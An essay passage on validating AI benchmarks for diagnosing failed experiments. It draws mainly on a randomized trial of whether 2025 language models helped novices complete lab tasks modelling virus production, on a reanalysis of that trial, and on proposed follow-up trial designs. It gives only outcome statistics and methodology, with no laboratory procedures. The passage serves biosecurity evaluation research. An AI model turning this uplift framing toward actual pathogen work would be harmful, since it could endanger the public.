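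Once the test is built, researchers need to check whether it measures diagnosis. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating an AI evaluation like any other experiment and asking what it measured and which claims that supports. One check is whether people known to be good at fixing experiments score higher than equally well-read people who are not. This is a better check than agreement between graders, which is not enough because two graders can share a mistaken idea of a good answer. The most demanding check is whether a high score predicts success in a laboratory.

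The Active Site trial came closest to such a check, although it wasn't designed to validate a benchmark. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities by early 2025. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models of that generation could help beginners do real laboratory work.

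They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks without human guidance. Three core tasks together modelled producing a virus from genetic material, using a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

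| Task | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main result was the last row, which represents four people in one group and five in the other, and the difference was not significant. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says many experts had expected the models to help more. Forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

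So few people succeeded that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group given models got further on most of the intermediate steps. After seeing the data, the team chose to run an analysis combining all the tasks, which estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from 2025 models, but weak evidence that they had none.

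### What the novices' models got wrong

Several things could explain the contrast with the benchmark scores. Experts write the benchmark questions, and they know the right terms and which details to include. A beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the group given the models never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things. On this account, the models had enough knowledge, but the beginners had difficulty getting it from them.

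In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, challenge part of that account. They reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on how participants chose the materials and method for the DNA task, a step that people could complete on a computer.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the right materials and only 12 of those succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and according to the notebooks, many of them then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and four of these used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as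 high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

The 2025 models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. They expect a new trial might find a larger benefit.

That is plausible, but the new models' better advice has not yet been tested with beginners doing lab work. The 41% is also an upper estimate from a small group. The people who chose correctly may have been generally more capable, and those who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway. The figures cover only the group with models, so they don't show how many people in the other group made the same mistakes.

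The reanalysis matters for a test of diagnosis because it separates stages that the final result had combined. The trial's results alone could not show whether the advice was bad or the beginners couldn't carry it out. Like a failed prediction in Duhem's argument, a poor laboratory result could have several causes, including a fault in the model, the person or the benchmark that had predicted success.

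### A more direct check

The trial measured beginners working with a model, so it can't settle whether a benchmark predicts what an agent does by itself. A more direct check would be to give agents the diagnosis test and then have them deal with hidden faults on automated equipment. With ten agents, the correlation between the two sets of scores would have to reach about 0.63 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even then, the scores might correlate only because generally stronger agents do better on both. To show that it measures more than general ability, the diagnosis test would have to predict success with the hidden faults better than an ordinary science exam does.

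A trial could test whether agents help working scientists by randomising failed experiments instead of people. Whenever an experiment failed in a participating laboratory, a random draw would decide whether the researchers got an agent's diagnosis or proceeded as usual. Investigators would record whether the experiment was working two weeks later and how many tests it took to fix it. If researchers normally fixed 40% of failures in that time and the agent's diagnoses raised this to 55%, about 170 failures in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

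*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such trials can take months to plan and run. The agents will probably be out of date by the time the results arrive, as the models in the Active Site trial were. The test itself may stay useful for longer. If its scores predicted success in the laboratory for one generation of agents, that would be a reason to trust it for the next, at least until scores approached the maximum or the test items leaked.
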